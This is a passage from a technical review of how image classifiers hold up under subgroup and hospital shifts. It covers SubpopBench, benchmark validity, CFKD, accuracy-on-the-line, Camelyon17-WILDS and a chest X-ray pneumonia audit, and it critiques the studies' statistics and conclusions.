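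| Classifier retraining | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 68.1% | 78.2% | 31.1% | 66.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 74.4% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Last-layer retraining has the highest mean, 6.3 points above standard training, but the gain comes from CheXpert, Waterbirds, CelebA and one multi-hospital X-ray dataset. On the other eight datasets, it was about 0.6 points worse than standard training on average. Its 89.0% on Waterbirds may also be partly due to the dataset's validation set, in which half of each class has a mismatched background. Refitting the last layer on those images gives some of the benefit of group labels without using any.

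Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets by their dominant type of shift. Existing methods consistently helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance but hardly helped with attribute imbalance, and they tended to do slightly worse than standard training when the test images had unseen attributes. In one exception, a form of classifier retraining reached 33.1% on Living17, compared with 27.7% for standard training. But this was the best of 16 alternatives, and some of them would probably beat standard training by chance.

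Yang and colleagues investigated why the type of shift matters by balancing the data separately for the layers that compute the network's features and for the classifier that uses them. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy from standard training, in percentage points.

| Dominant shift | Balancing while learning features | Balancing while fitting the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
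| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The first two rows are consistent with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that standard training learns adequate features but weights them badly. In attribute imbalance, the rare attribute doesn't predict either label, so a new classifier has no shortcut to drop. The network may have had too few images with that attribute to learn good features for them. Yang and colleagues conclude that standard features are good enough only for certain shifts, but they base this on a gain of only 1.1 points. Neither kind of balancing can add images with an attribute that is absent from the training data.

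Pretraining on more images helped more consistently. Worst-group accuracy rose when Yang and colleagues replaced the usual ImageNet pretraining with a larger version of ImageNet, and rose again when they used a still larger collection. Their comparison of ResNets with vision transformers, a newer type of image network, gave mixed results.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice lost 40.5 points of worst-group accuracy on CelebA when they chose its settings by average accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested an alternative, worst-class accuracy, which is the accuracy on the label the classifier does worst on and requires only the ordinary labels. They used several criteria to decide when to stop training and compared each with an oracle that always picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many points of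 worst-group accuracy each criterion lost relative to the oracle.

| Stop at the highest validation value of | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Mean accuracy over classes | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy works well here largely because the worst group often has a rare label. A network that never predicts "blond" has an overall accuracy of about 85% on CelebA but a worst-class accuracy of zero. The criterion therefore rejects networks that do poorly on blond people in general, which also helps accuracy on blond men. But it is a poor measure of accuracy on blond men, since they make up only 5.7% of the blond training portraits. At that proportion, a fall from 80% to 40% on blond men would lower the accuracy for "blond" by only 2.3 points.

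Selecting models by worst-class accuracy can fail completely when a shortcut works equally well for every label. With the group proportions of the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that uses only the background has a worst-class accuracy of 95%, so this criterion would rank it above a classifier that is 90% accurate on every group. The balanced validation set of Waterbirds avoids this problem, but a developer's own validation set would probably be as skewed as the training set.

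The averages of 1.8 and 15.0 points come from six datasets, which do not include Waterbirds. Two of the six contain text, and Yang and colleagues classify only CelebA and MetaShift as having a spurious correlation. The result is therefore good evidence for using worst-class accuracy when classes are imbalanced, but weaker evidence that worst-class accuracy can replace group labels when the main problem is a spurious correlation.

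Yang and colleagues found that group labels for training greatly improved methods designed to use them, such as Group DRO, but had no effect on standard training or Just Train Twice.

### Why precision can fall as worst-group accuracy rises

Many of the successful methods balance the classes or groups, which makes a classifier more likely to predict a rare label. On CelebA, where 14.9% of the training portraits show blond hair, training on equal numbers of both classes multiplies the classifier's predicted odds of "blond" by 0.851/0.149, or 5.7. If its probabilities were accurate before balancing, it now predicts "blond" whenever the real chance is above 14.9%, instead of above 50%.

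The prediction changes only for portraits with a 14.9% to 50% chance of being blond, and most of these aren't blond. Of 1,000 portraits with a 30% chance, the classifier now correctly labels 300 more as blond and wrongly labels 700 more as blond. Accuracy on blond men and blond women rises, while precision for "blond" falls. Worst-group accuracy also rises, as long as accuracy on the non-blond groups is still higher than on blond men.

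This helps explain the negative correlation that Yang and colleagues found between the two measures, which they call a fundamental trade-off. The trade-off is hard to avoid when a method only changes how readily a network predicts each label, but a network with better features can improve on both measures. A paper that reports a gain in worst-group accuracy should also report precision at the class proportions expected in use, so that readers can tell a better classifier from one that just predicts the rare label more often.

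### Whether the benchmarks agree

A ranking of methods is useful mainly if it carries over to other datasets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the rankings in the SubpopBench results and found that they often differ between datasets. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++.

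That reversal depends on which results one uses. In the setting without attribute labels, last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets. NICO++ is also very noisy. Standard training scored 35.0% there, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points over three runs, and two methods scored exactly 33.3% in every run, which suggests that the worst group has only a few test images. Bell and colleagues note that the methods' scores vary about as much on NICO++ as on Waterbirds, so the benchmarks don't disagree simply because every method already does well on one of them. But if much of the variation on NICO++ is noise, its ranking of methods would disagree with that of almost any other benchmark.

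Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a benchmark of spurious correlations:

1. *ERM failure:* standard training should be clearly less accurate on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. *Discriminative power:* different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
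3. *Convergent validity:* the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

The third test requires a measure of similarity. Normalised mutual information captures only how strongly the label and the attribute go together. Bell and colleagues also wanted to take account of how easily a network learns each of them, so they trained the same network twice, once in the standard way and once with each image weighted inversely to the size of its group. Their statistic K compares the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

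K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, standard model)]

A high K means that much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. If K is a natural logarithm averaged over images, as the size of the values suggests, then the reweighted model typically assigns the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability on Waterbirds and 11 times as much on CelebA. Mutual information ranks these two datasets in the opposite order.

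Bell and colleagues checked K by altering the images. On Waterbirds, K rose when they strengthened the correlation or made the bird harder to recognise, and fell when they added noise to the background. They also built Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants, which has a geographic attribute that a simple classifier couldn't detect.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, standard training | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
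|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The last column shows how fast the correlation between two benchmarks' scores falls as the difference in their K values grows. For Waterbirds, it falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference. Bell and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet backgrounds benchmark fails all three tests, and that Animals vs. Plants and a text benchmark, MultiNLI, fail only the third.

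The conclusion about ImageNet backgrounds is convincing but narrow. SubpopBench has no attribute labels for this dataset, so reweighting by group has little to correct, and a K near zero is unsurprising. The dataset can still be a useful test of robustness to new backgrounds, which is how Yang and colleagues classify it.

The third test is weaker evidence than the first two. Each slope is computed from a handful of other benchmarks, so one unusual benchmark can change it considerably. Citybirds is also nearly the same dataset as Waterbirds and has the same K, so including it probably makes both look more valid. Agreement among benchmarks also doesn't guarantee that any of them predicts performance on real data.

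Bell and colleagues recommend that developers compute K for their own dataset, find the benchmark with the closest K and use the method that did best there. They tested this on eight image datasets, treating each in turn as the new dataset. The recommended method did best or tied for best on five of the eight, but some of the margins were tiny, and on MetaShift it was 7.7 points worse than group resampling. Average worst-group accuracy across the eight datasets was 71.8% with the recommended method, 72.3% when always using group resampling and 71.5% when always using Group DRO.

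The recipe therefore has no clear advantage over always resampling by group. Computing K also requires group labels and two trained models, and a developer who has those could compare a few methods directly on the dataset. K may be more useful for diagnosis. For example, Dollar Street's low K suggests that poor accuracy in some regions has causes other than a spurious correlation, and that methods designed for spurious correlations may not fix it.

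Bell and colleagues also argue on ethical grounds that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark, because its gender labels are binary and come from outside annotators.

### When there are only a few minority images

The standard benchmarks have dozens or thousands of minority images for training and usually more for validation. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested methods with far fewer. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. In the symmetric version of a dataset, 98% of the images in each class had that class's usual attribute. In the asymmetric version, only one class had this imbalance and the other was evenly split.

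They used four datasets in both versions: synthetic squares on dark or bright backgrounds, smiling faces with a faint or bold watermark, blond hair with gender as the spurious attribute, and tissue images from two hospitals (Camelyon17). A ninth setting, Follicles, consisted of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size happens to correlate with their growth stage. They trained a small ResNet from scratch on each dataset, then applied five methods to correct it.

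Three of the methods come from explainable AI, which studies what a network's decisions depend on. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both first find a direction in the network's features that represents the spurious attribute. One way to find it is to take images of a single class and subtract the average features of those without the attribute from the average of those with it. P-ClArC then gives every image the same value along this direction, so that later layers can't use it to tell images apart. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on how much its output changes when the features move along that direction.

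Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds new images:

1. A generative model changes a training image slightly until the classifier's prediction flips.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the true label has changed as well.
3. If it hasn't, the classifier reacted to something irrelevant, such as the watermark. The edited image joins the training set with its original label.
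4. The classifier's last layer is refitted on the enlarged set.

Many of these edited images show a rare combination of label and attribute, so CFKD enlarges the minority groups without group labels. In the results below, the other four methods had the true group labels. The results show worst-group accuracy in five of the nine settings and the mean over all nine.

| Method | Squares, symmetric | Smiling, asymmetric | Blond, symmetric | Camelyon17, asymmetric | Follicles | Mean of nine |
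|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8% | 1.0% | 38.2% | 42.1% | 48.1% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 4.8% | 1.5% | 35.8% | 60.5% | 70.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 50.3% | 42.7% | 39.4% | 75.6% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 37.3% | 14.3% | 38.8% | 65.3% | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 53.6% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 54.9% | 66.7% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 88.3% | 84.4% | 52.1% | 36.2% | 66.7% | 63.4% |

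Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistently effective method. It had the highest mean accuracy over the four groups in six of the nine settings, but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. On average, its worst-group accuracy was 2.9 points above that of RR-ClArC. On asymmetric Camelyon17, its worst-group accuracy was lower than with no correction, and Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why.

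Bender is one of CFKD's inventors, and Delzer co-wrote a later paper on it, so this is not an independent test of the method. The design also gave CFKD an important advantage by using a model trained on group-balanced data as its teacher, instead of a person. CFKD therefore indirectly used information that the other methods lacked. A human expert might provide equally good judgments, but the experiment didn't test this.

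The older methods also ran under unfavourable conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining the last layer on held-out images, but Delzer and Bender retrained it on 32 training images for most datasets, eight per group. The network usually classified all of them correctly already, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. They chose this design to give every method the same data and acknowledge that it probably hurt last-layer retraining. On Follicles, where they had 372 images and the network hadn't fitted them all, last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy. Group DRO also started from a network that had already memorised most of its training data. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these methods compare when a developer can set aside more minority images.

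Perhaps the most useful finding is that validation accuracy is unreliable when a group has only two validation images. The group's measured accuracy can then only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right on 40% of a group has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such classifiers and their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one has a perfect score. The risk of choosing a classifier that scored well by chance is especially high for methods with many settings to tune, such as RR-ClArC. On asymmetric blond hair, P-ClArC had its highest validation accuracy when applied at the first layer, but its highest test accuracy at the sixth.

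Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the group labels with SpRAy, a method that clusters maps of the image regions a network relied on. It worked reliably only for the synthetic squares. On Camelyon17, it sometimes grouped images by a black bar at the edge instead of by hospital, and in the blond hair task it separated images by background colour instead of gender. Even where SpRAy gave usable labels, the automatic clusters were almost always poor, so Delzer and Bender had to draw them by hand.

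Inaccurate group labels sometimes led to better results. On symmetric smiling faces, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 4.8% with the true labels to 40.8% with the inferred ones, although only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there. The most likely explanation is that selecting a model using two validation images per group was close to choosing at random. Single comparisons between methods in this study therefore deserve little weight.

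### Whether average accuracy predicts subgroup accuracy

When there are too few minority images to measure accuracy on them, a developer might hope to infer it from average accuracy. Earlier studies of distribution shift gave some reason for this. They found that, across many models, accuracy on new data often rises almost linearly with accuracy on data like the training set when both are plotted on a suitable scale, a pattern called "accuracy on the line".

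Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, tested whether the linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy holds when the proportions of subpopulations change. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, varying the type of network, the length of training and other settings. In a typical training set, 90% of the images came from a majority subpopulation and 10% from a minority, while the test set had equal numbers of each.

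Accuracy on the minority was closely but nonlinearly related to accuracy on the majority. The curve was most pronounced on the three datasets with spurious correlations, including Waterbirds and MetaShift. Over part of the range on these datasets, models that were more accurate on the majority were consistently less accurate on the minority. On the other three datasets, the usual change of scale made the relationship linear.

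A controlled experiment supports the view that the spurious correlation causes the curvature. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 small photographs and had networks separate things that fly from things that don't, with vehicle or animal as the spurious attribute. They kept the numbers of each class and each attribute fixed and changed only how strongly class and attribute were correlated. The relation became more curved as the correlation grew stronger. The curve also appeared in networks trained from scratch and, on MetaShift, in networks trained with Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation.

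Average accuracy hardly reflects performance on the minority. Suppose one model is right on 98% of the majority and 40% of the minority, and another is right on 95% of the majority and 70% of the minority. Their average accuracies are 92.2% and 92.5% on a 90:10 mixture, but 69.0% and 82.5% when the two groups are equally common. The shift widens the gap from 0.3 points, which could easily be noise in a moderately sized test set, to 13.5 points.

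This is consistent with the positive relation that Yang and colleagues found between worst-group accuracy and adjusted accuracy. Adjusted accuracy gives every group equal weight, so the worst group directly affects both measures. Calculating it also requires group labels, which a developer in this situation lacks.

Another approach estimates accuracy in the new setting from unlabelled images. In earlier work, the share of images on which two networks agree followed the same line as their accuracy, so researchers could estimate accuracy from agreement alone. Liang and colleagues found that this still worked well without spurious correlations but systematically overestimated accuracy with them. Two networks that both rely on the background make the same mistakes on waterbirds on land, and their agreement on these wrong answers raises the estimate. Liang and colleagues instead recommend plotting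 majority accuracy against minority accuracy for all candidate models before choosing one, which again requires labelled images from the minority.

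## Experiments that hold out a hospital

Balancing or reweighting groups can only help groups that appear in the training data. A hospital that adopts a classifier has often contributed no images to that data. To measure a classifier's accuracy at a new hospital, researchers leave all of one hospital's images out of training and test on them.

### Tumour detection at an unseen hospital

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, consists of 96×96-pixel patches, each about 0.09 mm across, cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The task is to tell whether the central 32×32 pixels of a patch contain any tumour. The 50 slides come from five hospitals in the Netherlands, ten from each, and pathologists outlined the tumours by hand.

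| Part of the dataset | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| Validation, familiar hospitals | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation, unseen hospital | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

Half the patches from each hospital contain tumour, so recognising the hospital doesn't help a classifier predict the label. The fifth hospital is difficult because its images look different.

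Tissue is nearly transparent, so laboratories stain it before scanning. The usual dyes turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. The shades depend on the dyes, the staining time and the thickness of the slice, and scanners also differ in how they record colour and fine detail. According to Koh and colleagues, earlier work found that staining was the main source of variation between these hospitals. Tumours often have large, crowded nuclei, so a network may learn that darker patches contain tumour and then miss tumours at a hospital with paler stains.

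### The original baselines

Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch with four methods. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the mean and covariance of the network's features. Invariant risk minimisation and Group DRO treated each training hospital as a group. The table shows mean accuracy over ten random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

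| Method | Fifth hospital | Fourth hospital | Familiar hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.3% (6.4) | 84.9% (3.1) | 93.2% (5.2) |
| CORAL | 59.5% (7.7) | 86.2% (1.4) | 95.4% (3.6) |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 64.2% (8.1) | 86.2% (1.4) | 91.6% (7.7) |
| Group DRO | 68.4% (7.3) | 85.5% (2.2) | 93.7% (5.2) |

With standard training, accuracy fell 22.9 points from the training hospitals to the fifth hospital, and none of the other methods reduced the drop. Group DRO's failure is unsurprising because it guards against any mixture of the three training hospitals, but not against a new hospital.

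Two runs of standard training that differ only in their seed are typically about 9 points apart at the fifth hospital, so single runs are a poor basis for comparing methods. With ten runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 3 points. CORAL is therefore clearly worse than standard training, while Group DRO is indistinguishable from it. Koh and colleagues ask for ten seeds in leaderboard submissions for this dataset, compared with three for the other datasets.

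### Whether the hospital causes the drop

To test whether the fifth hospital's patches are just harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides, chosen at random, into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, though the added slide held only about 6% of the hospital's patches and made up less than 2% of the enlarged training set. Much of the drop must therefore come from the lack of training data from that hospital. Adding the slide also changes the problem from domain shift to subpopulation shift, because the fifth hospital is now a small group in the training data.

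The 22.9-point drop may still overstate the effect of changing hospitals. The familiar-hospital patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the 93.2% doesn't measure accuracy on new patients at those hospitals. The classes are balanced within each hospital but not within each slide. A slide with a large tumour contributes mostly tumour patches, so a network could learn to associate that slide's shade with tumour. This shortcut would still work on the familiar-hospital validation patches but not on any new slide. A fairer baseline would use new slides from the three training hospitals, but the dataset has none.

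### A rerun in 2026

Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) again used a DenseNet-121 in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*. It was 96.6% accurate on the familiar hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% accurate on the two held-out ones. They were testing a statistical method and wanted a classifier that did poorly at new hospitals, so the similarity between this drop and the original one doesn't mean that six years of research failed to reduce it.

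They also report that the classifier's mean prediction on the held-out hospitals was 0.339, although half the patches contain tumour. The errors are therefore mostly missed tumours. If the predictions are yes-or-no answers, this mean and the two accuracies imply that the classifier found only 55% to 60% of tumour patches but was right on roughly 87% to 91% of normal ones. The average accuracy of about 70% to 75% would then be well above the accuracy on tumour patches, the group that matters most to patients. If the predictions are probabilities, these shares could differ.

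The statistical method estimates what share of a new hospital's patches contain tumour, using a small labelled sample and the classifier's predictions on the rest. It learns from the labelled sample how the classifier's errors vary and corrects the predictions accordingly. With at least 200 labelled patches, the corrected predictions reduced the mean squared error of the estimate to between 53% and 58% of the error from using the labels alone. With uncorrected predictions, the figure was 76% to 104%, so the classifier sometimes made the estimate slightly worse. A classifier that transfers poorly can therefore still be useful with a few labelled patches from the new hospital, at least for estimating how common tumours are.

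### What narrows the gap

Staining is the main difference between the hospitals, so the most direct remedy is to vary the colours during training. Stain augmentation randomly changes the colours of each training patch while keeping its label. This makes colour a less reliable cue, so the network has to rely more on the shape and arrangement of cells. Stain normalisation instead converts all images to similar colours. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which stain augmentation closed the accuracy gap on a related dataset from the same slides, even though its training images came from only one hospital.

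That result doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, because augmentation protects against the colour changes it imitates, and a new hospital may also have a scanner with different sharpness or patients with a rarer type of cancer. Koh and colleagues therefore consider the general problem unsolved. They keep separate leaderboards for general-purpose methods and for methods that use colour augmentation or pretraining, because a gain from better handling of stains is little evidence that a training algorithm would help with other shifts.

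Pretraining on ordinary photographs seems to help less with consistency. In *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the fifth hospital easier to predict from accuracy at the familiar ones. Strong data augmentation considerably reduced the variation between models but did not remove it.

Pretraining on pathology slides could work better, because the network would see many more stains. But the pretraining slides may include some from the test hospital. The original Camelyon17 collection contains another 950 slides from the same five hospitals, without tumour outlines. A network pretrained on all of them would already have seen the fifth hospital's stains, so its accuracy there would no longer show how well it handles an unseen hospital. Anyone comparing pretrained networks on this dataset needs to know which hospitals supplied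 the pretraining slides.

Koh and colleagues got better test results when they chose settings using validation images from the fourth hospital, which was absent from training, instead of images from the training hospitals. A network that depends on the training hospitals' stains scores worse on images from a new hospital. But accuracy at one new hospital does not reliably predict accuracy at another. CORAL and invariant risk minimisation had the highest accuracy at the fourth hospital and the lowest at the fifth. Among runs of standard training that differed only in their seed, accuracy also varied much more at the fifth hospital than at the fourth. This is partly because Koh and colleagues stopped each run when accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest, which also makes the figures for that hospital somewhat optimistic.

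### Accuracy on the line

If a classifier's accuracy at familiar hospitals reliably predicted its accuracy elsewhere, developers could choose the best model without data from the new hospital. Miller and colleagues found such a relation in many distribution shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, varying the model type, settings, amount of data and length of training, and compared each model's accuracy on new data from the training source with its accuracy on a shifted test set.

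After a change of scale, the points often fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) + b

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. R² measures the fit and equals 1 when all points lie exactly on the line. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models on a recreated version of CIFAR-10 and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, it was 0.881 for pretrained models but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

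Models that fall on a line can all lose accuracy under the shift and still keep the same order. If a is 0.7 and b is zero, a model with 95% accuracy in distribution has about 87.5% out of distribution, and one with 99% has about 94.8%.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Each image is a list of d numbers that follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction, where the label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier with weights θ then satisfies

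Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

In the new setting, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

The first term is a line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. If that direction is random and unrelated to the classifier, the second term is on the order of 1/√d, which is close to zero when the number of image dimensions, d, is large.

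Camelyon17-WILDS is one of the exceptions, where Miller and colleagues found no precise linear trend. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the fifth hospital ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%. The variation remained when they averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so it isn't only noise from the random seed.

The simple model suggests one reason. A tumour classifier may well use colour, so a change of stain is not a random direction in the space of images. Two networks can have the same home accuracy while one relies on colour and the other on the shape of cells, and the model's second term then differs greatly between them. To produce the observed range at 95% home accuracy, that term would have to vary by about 1.6, roughly the value of Φ⁻¹(95%).

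Another possible reason is that patches from the same slide resemble each other. Miller and colleagues tested this by imitating it in CIFAR-10, replacing varied images with many altered copies of a few. Accuracy on the shifted test set became more variable, and repetition in the test set had a much larger effect than repetition in the training set. The 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides, so errors caused by the stain on a few slides can lower a network's accuracy by many points.

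Liang and colleagues found a curved relation, but majority accuracy still largely determined minority accuracy. On Camelyon17-WILDS, by contrast, accuracy at the training hospitals leaves most of the difference between good and bad models unexplained. Some models do well at every hospital, but Koh and colleagues conclude that developers cannot reliably identify them from the training and validation data alone.

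### When the hospital itself becomes a shortcut

In CXRMultisite, the classifier is trained on images from both test hospitals, but the hospital is a misleading cue. Yang and colleagues built this dataset for SubpopBench by pooling chest X-rays from two hospitals that differ in how common the label is. Of the 338,134 training images, 299,089 (88.5%) belong to the largest of the four groups and only 574 (0.2%) to the smallest.

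A made-up example shows how pooling creates the shortcut. Suppose 1% of the X-rays from hospital A and 90% of those from hospital B show an illness, and an X-ray has signs that are 20 times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one. By Bayes' rule, the patient has a 17% chance of being ill at hospital A and a 99% chance at hospital B. A classifier that recognises the hospital, for example from the scanner's contrast or a printed marker, will label a patient with these signs healthy at A and ill at B.

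These probabilities are correct as long as the mix of patients at each hospital stays the same. If hospital A opens a ward for this illness and half its X-rays now show it, the same signs mean a 95% chance of illness, but the classifier still treats them as a sign of health. Even before the change, its errors at hospital A fall mainly on the few ill patients, who have little effect on average accuracy.

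On CXRMultisite, Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 50.1% for standard training and 61.8% for the best method without group labels. The size of this gain is uncertain. If the test set has the same group proportions as the training set, its smallest group has only about 68 images. If that group is also the worst one, the 11.7-point gain amounts to about eight more X-rays classified correctly. The 61.8% is also the highest score among many methods, so chance probably raised it somewhat.

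The hospital may not be the only cause of the low accuracy. The group sizes imply that at most 11.5% of the training images have the rarer label. Yang and colleagues classify the dataset as having class imbalance and attribute imbalance as well as a spurious correlation. A method that predicts the rare label more often could raise worst-group accuracy without relying less on the hospital.

### Unfamiliar and misleading hospitals

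The two datasets test different failures, although both could appear in a report as "poor accuracy across hospitals".

| | Camelyon17-WILDS | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in training | Three | Two |
| Hospitals in the test | One unseen hospital | The same two |
| Link between hospital and label in training | None | Strong |
| Images most at risk | Those that look unlike the training images | Those with a rare pairing of hospital and label |
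| Use of hospital labels in training | Can encourage features that work at all the known hospitals | Can also identify and rebalance the rare pairings |

Camelyon17 tissue images can be used to test either a spurious correlation or an unseen hospital. Group DRO greatly improved worst-group accuracy in Delzer and Bender's asymmetric Camelyon17 task, where the hospital was correlated with the label. In the experiment by Koh and colleagues, where the test hospital was not in the training data, Group DRO was 1.9 points below standard training. The experiments used different networks and amounts of data, so the sizes of these effects aren't comparable, but one would expect this contrast because Group DRO can only reweight groups in the training data.

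Results were similar on the other WILDS datasets. The three alternatives to standard training clearly helped on only one, a collection of online comments where the worst group was a minority already present in the training data. Group DRO raised accuracy on that group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

To tell which problem a classifier has, a developer can compare patients with the same diagnosis across the training hospitals. If the classifier misses many more ill patients at the hospital where illness is rare, it may be using the hospital as a cue. If its accuracy is similar at all the training hospitals but drops at a new one, the drop suggests that the new hospital's images differ from the training images. A classifier can also have both problems. For example, if a third hospital's scanner resembles hospital A's, a classifier trained on the pooled X-rays may be less likely to predict illness there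 too.

### What one or two test hospitals can establish

One failure refutes the claim that a classifier works at every hospital. Together with the experiment that added a slide, the result at the fifth hospital also shows that unfamiliar images can cause a large drop in accuracy. But it doesn't show how large a drop to expect at a typical new hospital. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive, so it is probably harder than average.

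Accuracy on the held-out hospital is less precise than the number of patches suggests. If the 85,054 patches were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of only 0.16 points. But they come from ten slides, and neighbouring patches overlap. If accuracy varied between slides with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for the hospital would be about 3 points, and collecting more patches from the same slides would hardly reduce it.

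For predictions about other hospitals, the sample size is the number of hospitals. Vadlamani and colleagues' figures for two hospitals, 78.7% and 67.3%, have a mean of 73.0%. Even if the hospitals were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average hospital would run from about 1% to above 100%, so two hospitals give almost no information about the average. With ten hospitals and the same spread between them, the interval would be about 6 points either side of the mean.

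Holding out each of the five hospitals in turn would give five results instead of one or two, though they wouldn't be fully independent because the training sets overlap. It would also show whether the fifth hospital is unusual. But all five are in the Netherlands, so the results wouldn't show how a classifier performs in countries with different laboratories and patients.

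## Audits of medical imaging models across hospitals and patient groups

A disease is usually more common at some hospitals than at others, unlike in Camelyon17-WILDS, so a classifier can learn to use the hospital as a shortcut. Audits look for the resulting problems by testing a trained classifier at other hospitals or on separate groups of patients. Most of the audits below report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

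### The hospital as a sign of pneumonia

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a patient care network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121 models on X-rays from Mount Sinai, NIH or both. The table shows the models' AUC on test images from each source.

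| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The models trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other. Their results in Indiana didn't differ significantly from those at the hospital where they were trained, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop.

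The model trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, than on either training hospital separately, where it scored 0.805 and 0.733. It seems to lose the most in Indiana because its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.931. That figure is high because it also compares patients from different hospitals. In about 74% of the pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all these pairs right. It ties on the roughly 25% of pairs where both patients are from the same hospital, and ties count half, so its AUC should be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

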